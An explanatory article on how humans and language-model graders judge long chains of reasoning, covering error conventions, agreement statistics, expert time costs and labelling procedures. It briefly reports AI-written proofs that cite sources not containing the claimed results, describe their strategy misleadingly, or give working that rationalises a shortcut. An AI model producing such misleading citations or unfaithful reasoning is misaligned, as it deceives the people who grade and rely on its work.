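# Human and Language-Model Grading of Long Chains of Reasoning

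## What it means to grade reasoning and not only answers

Grading reasoning means judging whether an argument with several steps is sound, which is different from judging whether its conclusion is right. Examiners do it when they mark the working in a mathematics paper, and referees do it when they read a proof before publication. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have created much more reasoning to grade, because they write out long workings and whole proofs on request. People can also instruct them to read and mark arguments, which makes them a new kind of grader.

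A *chain of reasoning* is a written argument that leads from a problem to a conclusion in several steps, such as a proof, a legal analysis, or a model's working. A *step* is the smallest part of the chain that a grader marks separately. A *dependency* is the relation between a step and an earlier result that it uses. A chain is *sound* if every step it needs is correct and sufficiently justified under the stated grading standard.

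### A right answer from an invalid step

Suppose a tank holds 64 litres and contains 16, and someone has to find what percentage of it is empty. The working runs:

1. The full part of the tank is 16/64.
2. Striking out the 6 above and below the line, 16/64 = 1/4.
3. The empty part is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.
4. 3/4 is 75%, so the tank is 75% empty.

The answer is right, since 48 of the 64 litres are missing. Step 2 is still invalid because the 6 is a digit, not a factor, and striking out digits gives the right fraction only by accident. With a 62-litre tank, the same method would turn 16/62 into 1/2 and imply that the tank is half empty, when it would be about 74% empty. Steps 3 and 4 introduce no new errors, but they depend on the fraction 1/4, which the working never established.

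*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines dependency precisely. A step's premises are a minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it, so the step can no longer be verified if any one of them is removed. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the step it supports turns the chain into a directed acyclic graph, which is a network without loops. In the tank example, the graph is a straight line, so a fault in step 2 affects every later step. In a longer argument, a step may depend on something several pages earlier and on nothing in between.

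Final-answer checking compares only the conclusion with a known correct answer. A program extracts the answer, puts it into a standard form and looks for a match. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as efficient, inexpensive and fully automated. The length of the working hardly affects how long the check takes, whereas reading the steps takes a qualified person hours. But the check passes the tank argument, and it can't assess a proof, where the problem itself usually states the conclusion. A wrong answer does show that something failed, so *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a right answer as necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution.

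Such accidents also happen in harder problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem that asked for the sum m + n, where an invalid method produced the wrong pair of numbers but the right total, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both make 29. In another case, a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line wrote x = 73, the correct value. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models reached the correct answer 117 times on 146 olympiad-style problems, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers. In one group of 31 problems, 13 answers were correct and none of the 13 had sound reasoning. The proportion depends on the problems and the models, so the 49.6% may not hold for other material.

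### The questions a grader may face

A grader who checks only whether each step is true can miss faulty reasoning. Every line of the tank argument is true, including 16/64 = 1/4, so all of them would pass. To find the fault, the grader has to ask whether each step is *justified*, meaning whether it follows from what it relies on. Pandit and colleagues had their expert annotators check each step for both truth and justification. A line of the form "X follows from Y" earned no credit if the solution had not properly justified or applied Y.

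How much justification a step needs depends on what the proof may take for granted. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, sorts the permissible sources into statements in the proof itself, non-trivial results from outside it, and trivial background rules. A step is valid if it follows from the proof's own statements and the outside results by the background rules. What counts as trivial depends on the reader, though. In one research-level proof, specialists took for granted that a certain group was linear, because their field treats such groups that way by convention. The proof did not state this condition, and Sun's automated grader, which lacked the convention, did not accept the step.

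A *rubric*, a set of written criteria for earning or losing credit, can settle some of this in advance. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides two rubrics for the same university-level proofs. The expert rubric allows a proof to leave implicit what is trivial to a specialist, while the course-specific rubric penalises using advanced theorems without deriving them. The same proof can be sound under the expert rubric and unsound under the course-specific one, so the definition of soundness has to mention a standard.

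A grader may also ask whether a step is *needed*. In the tank argument, a remark that 64 litres is 64,000 millilitres would be correct and justified but useless. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses PRMBench, a test set for step-by-step graders that separates redundant steps from invalid steps and missing conditions. Whether a step is needed matters most when the step is false. By the definition above, a false remark that no other step uses leaves the chain sound, and Wang and colleagues let their annotators disregard minor errors that did not affect the final answer. Pandit and colleagues, however, fail a whole solution if any step is wrong. Both policies are defensible, but they produce different grades for the same text.

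A grader of reasoning also has to check whether the argument is complete. A proof by cases may handle each case it considers correctly and still leave one out. In *Hard2Verify*, a model's solution to an olympiad problem treated the case where a certain integer is odd but ignored a branch where it is even. The human annotators marked the step as incomplete, while a model that graded the same step passed it. Omissions are hard to grade because there may be no false line to point to. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), manual inspection of disputed verdicts found 13 mistakes by an automated completeness checker. In 10 of them, the checker had accepted a solution that omitted an important step.

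### Steps that inherit a mistake

In the 62-litre tank example, striking out the 6 gives an incorrect 1/2. Step 3 correctly subtracts 1/2 from 1, and step 4 correctly converts the result to 50%. Graders follow two main conventions for steps that reason correctly from an earlier error.

School examiners commonly give credit for correct working that follows an error. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* calls this "error carried forward". A learner who uses a wrong value in later stages may still earn marks there if the later working is correct given the earlier mistake. In its *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), the Scottish examinations authority, SQA, tells markers to mark all the working after an error and provides a symbol, the cross-tick, for marks that a candidate earns by follow-through.

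The strict convention also marks wrong any later step that derives from a mistake. Pandit and colleagues use this convention and cite competition mathematics, where only an entirely correct solution receives full points. It suits someone checking whether a proof's conclusion holds. The other convention suits an examiner who wants to know what a candidate can do, because a candidate who makes one mistake can still show that she knows how to subtract fractions.

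Examination boards themselves switch between the conventions. Pearson's *General Instructions for Marking* labels some marks "ft", for follow through, and others "cso", for correct solution only. A candidate earns a "cso" mark only if their answer to that part of the question contains no errors. In a "Show that" question, the school exercise closest to a proof, the paper prints the result and the candidate has to derive it. SQA normally withholds follow-through credit for the last mark of such a question.

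Researchers have also handled inherited errors in other ways. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish a "native error", which is a fault in the step itself, from an "accumulation error", which is a valid step with at least one incorrect premise. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) likewise refers to propagated errors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after the first wrong one, on the grounds that the correctness of those later steps is undefined. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, grades later steps by whether they rely on the earlier error. If an early step wrongly reports a dog's bark, a later step that merely restates the position can still count as correct, but a step that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as wrong.

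For the 62-litre tank the arrangements work out like this:

| Convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 of 4 |
| Error carried forward | correct | wrong | correct | correct | 3 of 4 |
| Separate label | correct | native error | accumulation error | accumulation error | 1 of 4 |
| Cut after first error | correct | wrong | – | – | 1 of 2 |

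The chain is unsound under all four conventions. The choice of convention changes the step scores, so it also changes any measure of how often a grader agrees with experts on individual steps. A grader that carries errors forward will disagree with strict labels on half the steps in this example, even if it misreads nothing.

### The written argument and the process behind it

People often also want to know whether a model's working shows how it actually reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), working is faithful if the information that decides the answer passes from the problem into the written steps and from there to the answer. In unfaithful working, the model takes a shortcut, for instance from a misleading hint in the problem straight to the answer, and the written steps are an after-the-fact rationalisation.

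Reasoning can be sound without being faithful. A model might pick up "75%" from a hint, for example, and then write a flawless derivation. Reasoning can also be faithful but unsound, as it would be if the model really got its quarter by striking out sixes. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates the two in its instructions to graders, which allow a flawed but genuine line of reasoning to count as faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct across data sets and models.

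A grader judges an argument from its text alone, by checking whether the written steps support the conclusion. The grader does not need to know how the person or machine that wrote it arrived at those steps.

### Model graders and measures of agreement

A *model grader* is a language model that judges reasoning. Researchers also call it an LLM (large language model) judge, a verifier or a critic. It receives the problem and the chain of reasoning, sometimes with a rubric or a correct solution for comparison, and returns a verdict on each step, a verdict on the whole chain, or a score. Gonzalez and colleagues, for example, had models score proofs between 0 and 1 and counted 0.9 or more as a pass.

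Researchers test such a grader by comparing its verdicts with *expert labels*, the verdicts of qualified people on the same steps or chains. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of flawed chains (or steps) that the grader passes, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of sound ones that it fails. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the grader's accuracy on sound items and on flawed items, so guessing scores 50%.

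*Cohen's kappa* takes the plain rate of agreement between two graders and removes what chance would produce. In the formula that *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives, with agreement as a proportion between 0 and 1:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

If experts judge 90 of 100 proofs sound and 10 flawed, a grader that passes every proof agrees with them 90% of the time. Its accuracy is 100% on the sound proofs and 0% on the flawed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The experts pass 90% of the proofs and the grader passes 100%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The grader caught none of the flawed proofs, and its 90% agreement reflects only the share of sound proofs in the set.

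A second grader, right on 80% of the proofs of each kind, makes a useful comparison:

| Grader | Set | Agreement | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 sound, 10 flawed | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 90 sound, 10 flawed | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0.35 |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 50 sound, 50 flawed | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0.60 |

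Plain agreement ranks the useless grader first. Kappa ranks the two graders correctly on the 90-to-10 set, but it also rises from 0.35 to 0.60 when only the mix of proofs changes. When nearly all ratings fall into one category, kappa can be negative despite high agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on automated extraction of legal reasoning, reports one such case, with exact agreement of 78.6% and a kappa of −0.11.

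In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend that measure for choosing between graders because it does not depend on how common violations are. In their example, two graders judged 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. One missed 20 violations and the other missed 36. The grader that missed 36 had higher plain accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless items, but the other had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. They also object to kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, and correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. This objection holds only to the extent that the expert labels are correct. Kappa remains a reasonable measure of agreement between two experts when neither is the standard. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of missed violations and false alarms, so a person who worries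 more about accepting a flawed proof than about rechecking a sound one should look at the two rates separately.

Published error rates need careful reading because papers define "false positive" in opposite ways. Gonzalez and colleagues use the term for a flawed proof that the grader passes, as does *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), while Sun uses it for a valid proof that the grader rejects. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports false positive rates of up to 37.3% on correct proofs. These are false rejection rates, but a reader used to the opposite convention would conclude that the grader had passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention.

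The denominator can also differ. Wang and colleagues call a solution a false positive if it reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning, and they divide the number of false positives by the number of solutions with right answers. With the figures in *Right Is Not Enough*, that gives 59 out of 117, or 50%. The false acceptance rate of final-answer checking is the same 59 divided by all 88 flawed solutions, including the 29 with wrong answers, or 67%.

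## Why human effort grows with length and dependence

Grading the reasoning takes longer as the chain gets longer, unlike checking the final answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats human experts as the gold standard for grading proofs but notes that their cost and the time they need limit the research that can use them. A few projects have published enough about their labour to show how long the work takes.

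### How long experts take

Pandit and colleagues used over 500 hours of human labour to grade and review 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. That is about 2.5 hours a solution, or 16 minutes a step. Three rounds of review followed the first grading of each solution. Grading took 90 minutes on average and reviewing took 63, which apparently covers all three rounds, since 200 solutions at 153 minutes each come to 510 hours. The slowest solution took up to four hours. An average solution had 9.3 steps, so the first grading alone took nearly ten minutes a step, even though annotators could consult official solutions and use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

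Gonzalez and colleagues report over 1,000 hours of expert work on more than 1,300 university-level proofs, or about 46 minutes per proof. This figure also combines the time of everyone who worked on a proof. Two experts worked on each problem where possible, and a third adjudicated if they disagreed. If every proof had two graders, one reading took roughly 23 minutes. These experts gave each proof a single score, justified it and marked where the errors were, while Pandit and colleagues needed a verdict on every step. The problems differed too, so length alone doesn't explain the gap between 46 minutes and 2.5 hours.

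*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes faster grading. Its 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks, mostly for high-school competition problems, and graded about a tenth of them twice. If all 13 had worked forty-hour weeks, they would have averaged about 22 minutes per verdict, and the real figure is probably lower. The team thought judges could not reasonably spend hours on each problem, so it asked only for "correct" or "incorrect" and a short written reason.

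Refereeing at research level takes much longer. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 specialists refereed 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems whose human solutions had not yet been published. A solution could run to 12 pages. The editors sent each one to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked, and the referees graded them at a two-day meeting. That makes between 78 and 117 reports, or roughly three or four per referee. If the referees spent two eight-hour days on nothing else, each report took four to six hours, and each solution took about 12 hours of expert time. This estimate is based on the timetable and leaves out any reading before or after the meeting. By comparison, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems in the trial, produced its ten solutions for a total of only 117 dollars.

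These figures, averaged over whole collections, show that grading an argument takes anywhere from about twenty minutes to more than a working day, but not how the time grows as an argument gets longer. Looking at what a grader does at each step helps to estimate that growth.

### What a dependency costs

Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators detailed instructions. If a step used a theorem or an earlier result, the annotator had to confirm that all its conditions held, and then that the step stated and applied its consequence correctly. A step such as "Case 2 follows by a similar argument to Case 1" took more work. The annotator had to return to Case 1, find out whether its assumptions also held in Case 2, and check that the same calculation carried over, so checking one short line can require rereading a page of working.

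A simple formula shows how such work adds up. Suppose a chain has *n* steps, that checking one step in itself takes *a* minutes, and that looking up one earlier result takes *b* minutes. If every step states its premises, and no step has more than *k* of them, the whole chain costs at most

n(a + kb)

minutes. A chain twice as long then costs twice as much.

If the premises are unstated and any earlier step may matter, the grader has to consider one earlier step when checking step 2, two when checking step 3, and so on. The number of look-ups is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1), which equals n(n − 1)/2, so the cost rises to

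na + bn(n − 1)/2

With 5 minutes for a check, half a minute for a look-up and at most two premises a step, the formulas give these times:

| Steps | Premises stated | Premises unstated | Unstated, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 min | 72.5 min | 7.25 min |
| 25 | 150 min | 275 min | 11 min |
| 50 | 300 min | 862.5 min | 17.25 min |
| 100 | 600 min | 2,975 min | 29.75 min |

Grading a ten-step chain takes 12.5 minutes longer when the premises are unstated, which a grader might not notice. Grading a fifty-step chain takes five hours with stated premises and more than fourteen without them. When premises are unstated, the look-ups take as long as the checks at 21 steps, and beyond that they take longer.

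The numbers are illustrative. Pandit and colleagues' annotators took longer per step than either formula gives for a chain of nine or ten steps, so 5 minutes is probably too low for olympiad proofs. More importantly, the second formula describes a worst case, because few readers compare every step with every earlier one. A reader who has understood the first twenty steps remembers much of what those steps established, and a specialist recognises a standard lemma at once.

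Experienced referees also skim the routine parts and spend their time where the argument could fail. This saves a lot of work if they can find those places, but the length of a passage may not help them do so. The referees in the trial by Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly observed that AI solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. One solution to a probability problem relied on two lemmas that do not seem to appear in the sources it cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them.

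The formulas count only look-ups within the chain, so they leave out checks against external sources. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) distinguishes steps that a grader should check against an external source from steps that follow from earlier ones, and allows a step to need both checks. Finding a paper, reading its theorem and comparing the conditions takes far longer than half a minute.

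Fatigue also increases the effort of grading or lowers its quality. The formulas assume that a fixed number of minutes is enough to judge a step, but qualified readers miss things. When two judges disagreed in the project of Dekoninck and colleagues, it was usually because one had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. Fatigue may or may not have been the cause. To avoid such misses, a reader has to go more slowly or read the proof again.

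Grading time also depends on the purpose of the grading. A grader who only has to decide whether a chain is sound can stop at the first fatal error, so rejecting a flawed chain may take less time than passing a sound one. The grader can't stop early if every step needs a label. Under the strict convention, a later step fails once the grader sees that it uses the error, but under "error carried forward", the grader has to rework the later steps with the wrong value to see whether they deserve credit.

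### How false alarms add up

Longer chains also give a grader more opportunities to object to something that is correct. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* uses the rule that a chain is correct if every step is. Under this rule, a single false alarm is enough to fail a sound chain. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the probability of at least one false alarm in a sound chain of *n* steps is

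1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly fails at least one step in a fully correct chain is 9.6% for ten steps, 39.5% for fifty and 63.4% for a hundred. To keep that chance at 10% for a fifty-step chain, the grader could wrongly fail only about 0.2% of correct steps, or one in 475.

Each false flag then takes an expert's time, because someone has to establish that nothing is wrong. Out of 100 sound chains of fifty steps, about 40 would carry at least one false flag. At half an hour a chain, checking those 40 chains would take 20 hours. People raise false flags too. In the trial by Abouzaid and colleagues, a referee marked a step in a correct geometry solution as unclear, and further analysis showed that the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

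The assumption that mistakes are independent makes a large difference, and data from Pandit and colleagues allow a rough test of it. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model and the best of their model graders, wrongly failed 5.65% of correct steps. At 9.3 steps per solution, independent mistakes would have led it to fail about 42% of the sound solutions. It failed 14.3% of them (6 of 42).

The false alarms evidently came in clusters, likely in part because of the strict convention. A grader that wrongly objects to one step will also fail the later steps that use it, so a single misjudgement can produce several false alarms in the same solution. Many of the wrongly failed steps may also have been in flawed solutions, where they could not cause a sound solution to be rejected. The sound solutions may also have been shorter than average. The 39.5% is therefore better read as a warning than as a forecast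 of the false rejection rate for whole chains. Anyone who needs that rate should measure it on whole chains, not calculate it from the rate for steps.

### Who can do the checking

Fewer people are qualified to grade harder material. For competition problems, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad and people who had reached the final stages of selection for it. They did not assign undergraduate problems to judges without the necessary background, and they let any judge abstain from a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Gonzalez and colleagues matched 48 experts with doctoral-level training to problems in areas where they had published. For research problems, Abouzaid and colleagues asked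 the people who had contributed each problem to suggest referees, and needed several rounds of invitations to find three for each problem.

Specialist knowledge can greatly reduce the time needed to solve a problem or check a solution. The people who contributed a problem in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot compute, took several days to solve it. One referee remarked that someone sufficiently versed in certain earlier papers could have solved it in a few hours. Several referees also recognised a technique from those papers in the AI solutions, which did not cite them. A mathematician without that background could have checked the same solutions without recognising the technique, but would probably have needed much longer.

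Long arguments often draw on more than one area of expertise. The contributors of another problem in the trial, about an equation with random noise, estimated that their proof took four to five weeks. They said it required the right mix of people, because some had the idea for the main argument while others knew how to prove the estimates it needed. A referee who understands only one of these parts can check only that part. Two referees can divide the steps between them, but someone still has to check that the estimates supply exactly the conditions that the main argument uses. Dividing the work therefore helps a team less when the parts depend more on one another.

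### When the work grows more slowly

Writers can limit the growth in checking effort by stating the premises of each step. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) proposed a format called Natural Program, in which each step lists the smallest set of premises it needs, so that a checker can examine the step using only those premises. Mathematicians do something similar when they number equations and divide a proof into lemmas. A reader can then rely on a lemma without rereading its proof, and different people can check different blocks. In the effort formula, this keeps *k* small and the total effort close to proportional to the length.

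If the author has not listed the premises, a language model can try to recover them. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), GPT-5 identifies the earlier steps that each step directly relies on and explains why each one is necessary. The problem counts as step 0, since a step may use information given there.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to identify each step's premises. Asking about every pair of steps separately takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, or 1,225 for a fifty-step chain. Asking once per step for all its premises takes fifty. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, 89% of the premises that OpenAI's GPT-4o named were genuine when it was asked once per step, compared with 75% when it was asked about pairs. With pairwise questions, the model identified more of the genuine premises, 99% against 94%, but it often named steps that mattered only indirectly.

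Listing an extra premise wastes a look-up, but omitting one can make a valid step impossible to verify and so produce a false alarm. On harder competition problems, GPT-4o missed about 10% of the premises with the single question. The reference labels for this test came mostly from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers checked them by hand for a tenth of the data. The problems were also fairly short. In a research proof, a premise may be a convention that nobody wrote down, as with the linear group in Sun's example, and then no list of earlier steps will contain it. Automatic premise lists can save an expert much of the searching, but the expert still needs to be able to tell when a list is incomplete.

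Grading also takes less effort when some steps don't matter. Models often abandon one approach and start again, or make a slip and correct it a few lines later. Neither makes the chain unsound if the conclusion does not use the faulty step. If only 20 steps of a 50-step chain support its conclusion, a grader who can trace the premises back from the conclusion needs to check only those 20, which takes 120 minutes instead of 300 under the assumptions above. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and independent mistakes, the probability of at least one false alarm falls from 39.5% to 18.2%. If the steps don't state their premises, though, the grader must first check that nothing later relies on the abandoned steps and that the wrong value does not reappear after its correction, which brings back much of the look-up work.

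Referees already make allowances of this kind. In the trial by Abouzaid and colleagues, one AI solution included a description of its strategy that a referee called "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The description played no technical part in the proof, and the referee still rated the solution essentially flawless. Solutions that needed only minor revisions also passed, even if they contained a mathematical error. When referees were unsure whether a revision was minor, the editors told them to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the referee was finished with that solution, whereas a major revision would have required another round of checking.

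## Producing expert labels that can serve as a standard

Anyone who tests a grader against expert labels assumes that the labels are right. If an expert overlooks a flaw and labels a proof sound, a grader that finds the flaw will seem to raise a false alarm, and one that misses it will get credit. To prevent this, the people organising the marking set a standard of rigour, choose the unit to mark, write and pilot a rubric, and match experts to subjects. At least two experts then mark each item blind, someone settles their disagreements, and the organisers publish the disagreements with the labels.

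First Proof, which Abouzaid and colleagues run, has worked both with and without such a procedure. In February 2026 the organisers released ten research problems, gave the public a week to work on them and did not grade the solutions. Mathematicians discussed the AI solutions on an online forum and reached an informal consensus on which were correct. For the second batch, in June, the organisers copied the refereeing process of a mathematics journal and published the referees' reports.

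### The standard and the unit

Before experts start grading, they need to know how complete an argument has to be. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that minor errors are acceptable in a proof sketch but could cause severe accidents in production. If nobody sets a standard, each expert applies their own, and the labels depend on who graded which proof.

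Abouzaid and colleagues had referees choose among four verdicts: "essentially flawless" if the only complaints were stylistic, minor revisions, major revisions, or rejection if the solution's strategy was not clearly salvageable. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and correct solution could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations.

One AI solution to a geometry problem followed a published paper line by line in places, down to its letter labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human author for that, but under the rule on citations the solution passed because its mathematics was correct. Without the rule, a referee could have failed it for plagiarism, and the label would not have reflected the solution's soundness. "Minor revisions" still covers both correct mathematics with poor citations and mathematics with a small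 error. The organisers mark the two differently in their table of results, and anyone who needs strict soundness labels must separate them.

Experts can label each step or the whole chain. Two experts who both call a proof flawed may have different steps in mind, and one of them may be objecting to a correct step. A verdict on the whole proof hides this disagreement, so it helps to also ask where the error is. A team that collects only whole-proof verdicts and later wants step labels has to pay experts to read everything again. *AdvancedMathBench* has annotators judge the whole proof and record every relevant issue, including minor defects, up to the first fatal error.

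Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI described PRM800K, an early large collection of step labels, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label let the team postpone the decision on ambiguous steps. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, which saved work but left the later steps unlabelled.

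### The rubric and its pilot

The rubric then has to specify how many marks to deduct for each kind of fault. Gonzalez and colleagues had experts score each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure received 0.25, while one with an oversight in the exposition received 0.9. The instructions also gave full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution. Without that instruction, an expert may mark down a valid proof because it looks unfamiliar.

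In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a marking scheme for each of 145 competition problems. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be of high quality. The markers treated each scheme as a detailed reference rather than a rigid checklist, which helped them credit alternative solutions.

The same team piloted its scoring before the main work. Two experts independently marked 108 solutions, three for each of 36 problems. They discussed their disagreements, refined the protocol and passed on their experience to the other markers. Without a pilot, a team discovers unclear rules partway through the real marking, and the early labels follow a different standard from the late ones unless someone marks them again. Some of the First Proof referees had to ask the editors where the boundaries between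 the four verdicts were. A trial run on a few old solutions would probably have raised that question earlier.

Reference solutions need checking too, because every marker who relies on a wrong one may make the same mistake, and comparing their marks will not reveal it. Before Abouzaid and colleagues chose their problems, a human expert refereed each contributor's solution for clarity and correctness, and the contributors revised some solutions as a result.

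### Matching experts and marking blind

An expert from another field can follow most of a proof and still miss the error that invalidates it. In the First Proof trial, one AI solution claimed a complete proof that a random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. It cited a known result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a negligible set of points. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those points. All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors noted that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

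Blind marking means hiding from each grader who wrote the solution and what other graders thought of it. Graders who know that a solution came from a famous system may give it the benefit of the doubt or go looking for faults. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system had produced each one. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had to reach their own judgments. Hiding names does not remove every personal interest. One referee's identity was easy to guess because they complained that the solution had not cited their own paper.

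*AdvancedMathBench* shows its annotators model-generated assessments, error analyses and predictions of the first wrong step, so their marking is not blind. Annotators are told not to trust this material by default and to rely on their own mathematical judgment. The material may help them find errors faster. It could also make them less suspicious of steps that the models judged correct, and then the labels would agree with similar models partly because models had influenced them. If the labels will later be used to test a model grader, it is safer to collect the experts' verdicts before showing them the model's objections.

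Marking everything twice matters because a single marker misses some errors. Suppose an expert overlooks the fatal flaw in one out of five flawed proofs. A single marker would label 20 of 100 flawed proofs as sound. If two markers work independently, both catch the flaw in 64 proofs, exactly one catches it in 32, and both miss it in 4. If the organisers review the 32 disagreements and settle them correctly, only 4 wrong labels remain. Real markers do less well because a flaw that is subtle for one expert is often subtle for the other.

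### Settling disagreements

Without a rule for resolving disagreements, the label may be the verdict of whoever marked first. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (2026), two experts independently gave 48 olympiad solutions a whole-number score from 0 to 7 and wrote a justification for each. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a single grade. Discussion works well when one expert can point to an error the other missed, but less well when one is merely more persuasive, so the original scores are worth keeping.

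Ma and colleagues flagged a disagreement when two scores on the 0–7 scale differed by more than one point. The experts then had to agree on whether the proof was incorrect (0), showed partial progress (1–3), was nearly complete (4–6) or was fully correct (7), though their scores could still differ within the middle bands. Taken literally, this rule would not flag scores of 6 and 7, even though only one of the experts considers the proof fully correct. Missing such disagreements is harmless when a study reports average scores, but not when its purpose is to identify which proofs are sound.

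Averaging referees' scores produces a label without any discussion between them. In First Proof's third batch, a solution passes if its mean score for correctness is at least 0.5, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1. A solution with two scores of 0.5 therefore passes, and so does one with scores of 1 and 0, even though the referees in the second case may hold opposite views of a crucial step.

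In the second batch, the editors read all the reports on a solution and issued one verdict. Their hardest case was a solution about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence among objects. The solution relied on a claim that it attributed to two earlier works, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the gap and concluded that the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether that meant major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

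### How far experts agree

Abouzaid and colleagues do not state an overall rate of agreement, but their summaries make the referees' recommendations clear for 24 of the 39 solutions. For 22 of these, the referees who gave a recommendation chose the same verdict. The exceptions were the matroid solution and a solution in computability theory that one referee considered essentially flawless and another would have returned for minor revisions. In both cases, the referees still agreed on whether the solution passed or failed.

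The referees were unanimous on 22 of those 24 solutions, or 92%, which probably overstates how often referees would agree if they worked alone on harder cases. The referees could talk to one another, and the summaries of the other 15 solutions describe the criticisms without giving every recommendation. Twelve of the 22 unanimous verdicts were rejections, and some of those were easy, including two for solutions that tried to prove a false statement.

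Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied less experienced graders in an undergraduate computer science course. They took 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question in an assignment, which had five parts in sequence. One graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant graded each answer independently, and so did a model grader built on o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. For the quality of the solution, they chose the same rubric item this often:

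| Part of the question | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistants and model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% |
| E | 93% | 33% |
| All parts | 87% | 67% |

The assistants disagreed on 20 of 150 grades, and 17 of those were on parts C and D, so the overall agreement of 87% understates agreement on the easy parts and overstates it on the difficult ones. With only 30 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 95%. The percentages also don't correct for agreement by chance.

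Other figures vary widely. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two graders of the same undergraduate homework gave exactly the same mark only 32.3% of the time. The paper compares this with Moore's *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (2016), in which four mathematicians scored six student proofs on a 10-point scale. Their scores also varied significantly, although six proofs are too few for a numerical comparison. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, had 40% of their solutions marked by more than one expert and report over 90% agreement. If they counted scores within one point of each other as agreement, as their threshold for flagging suggests, their measure is much looser than an exact match.

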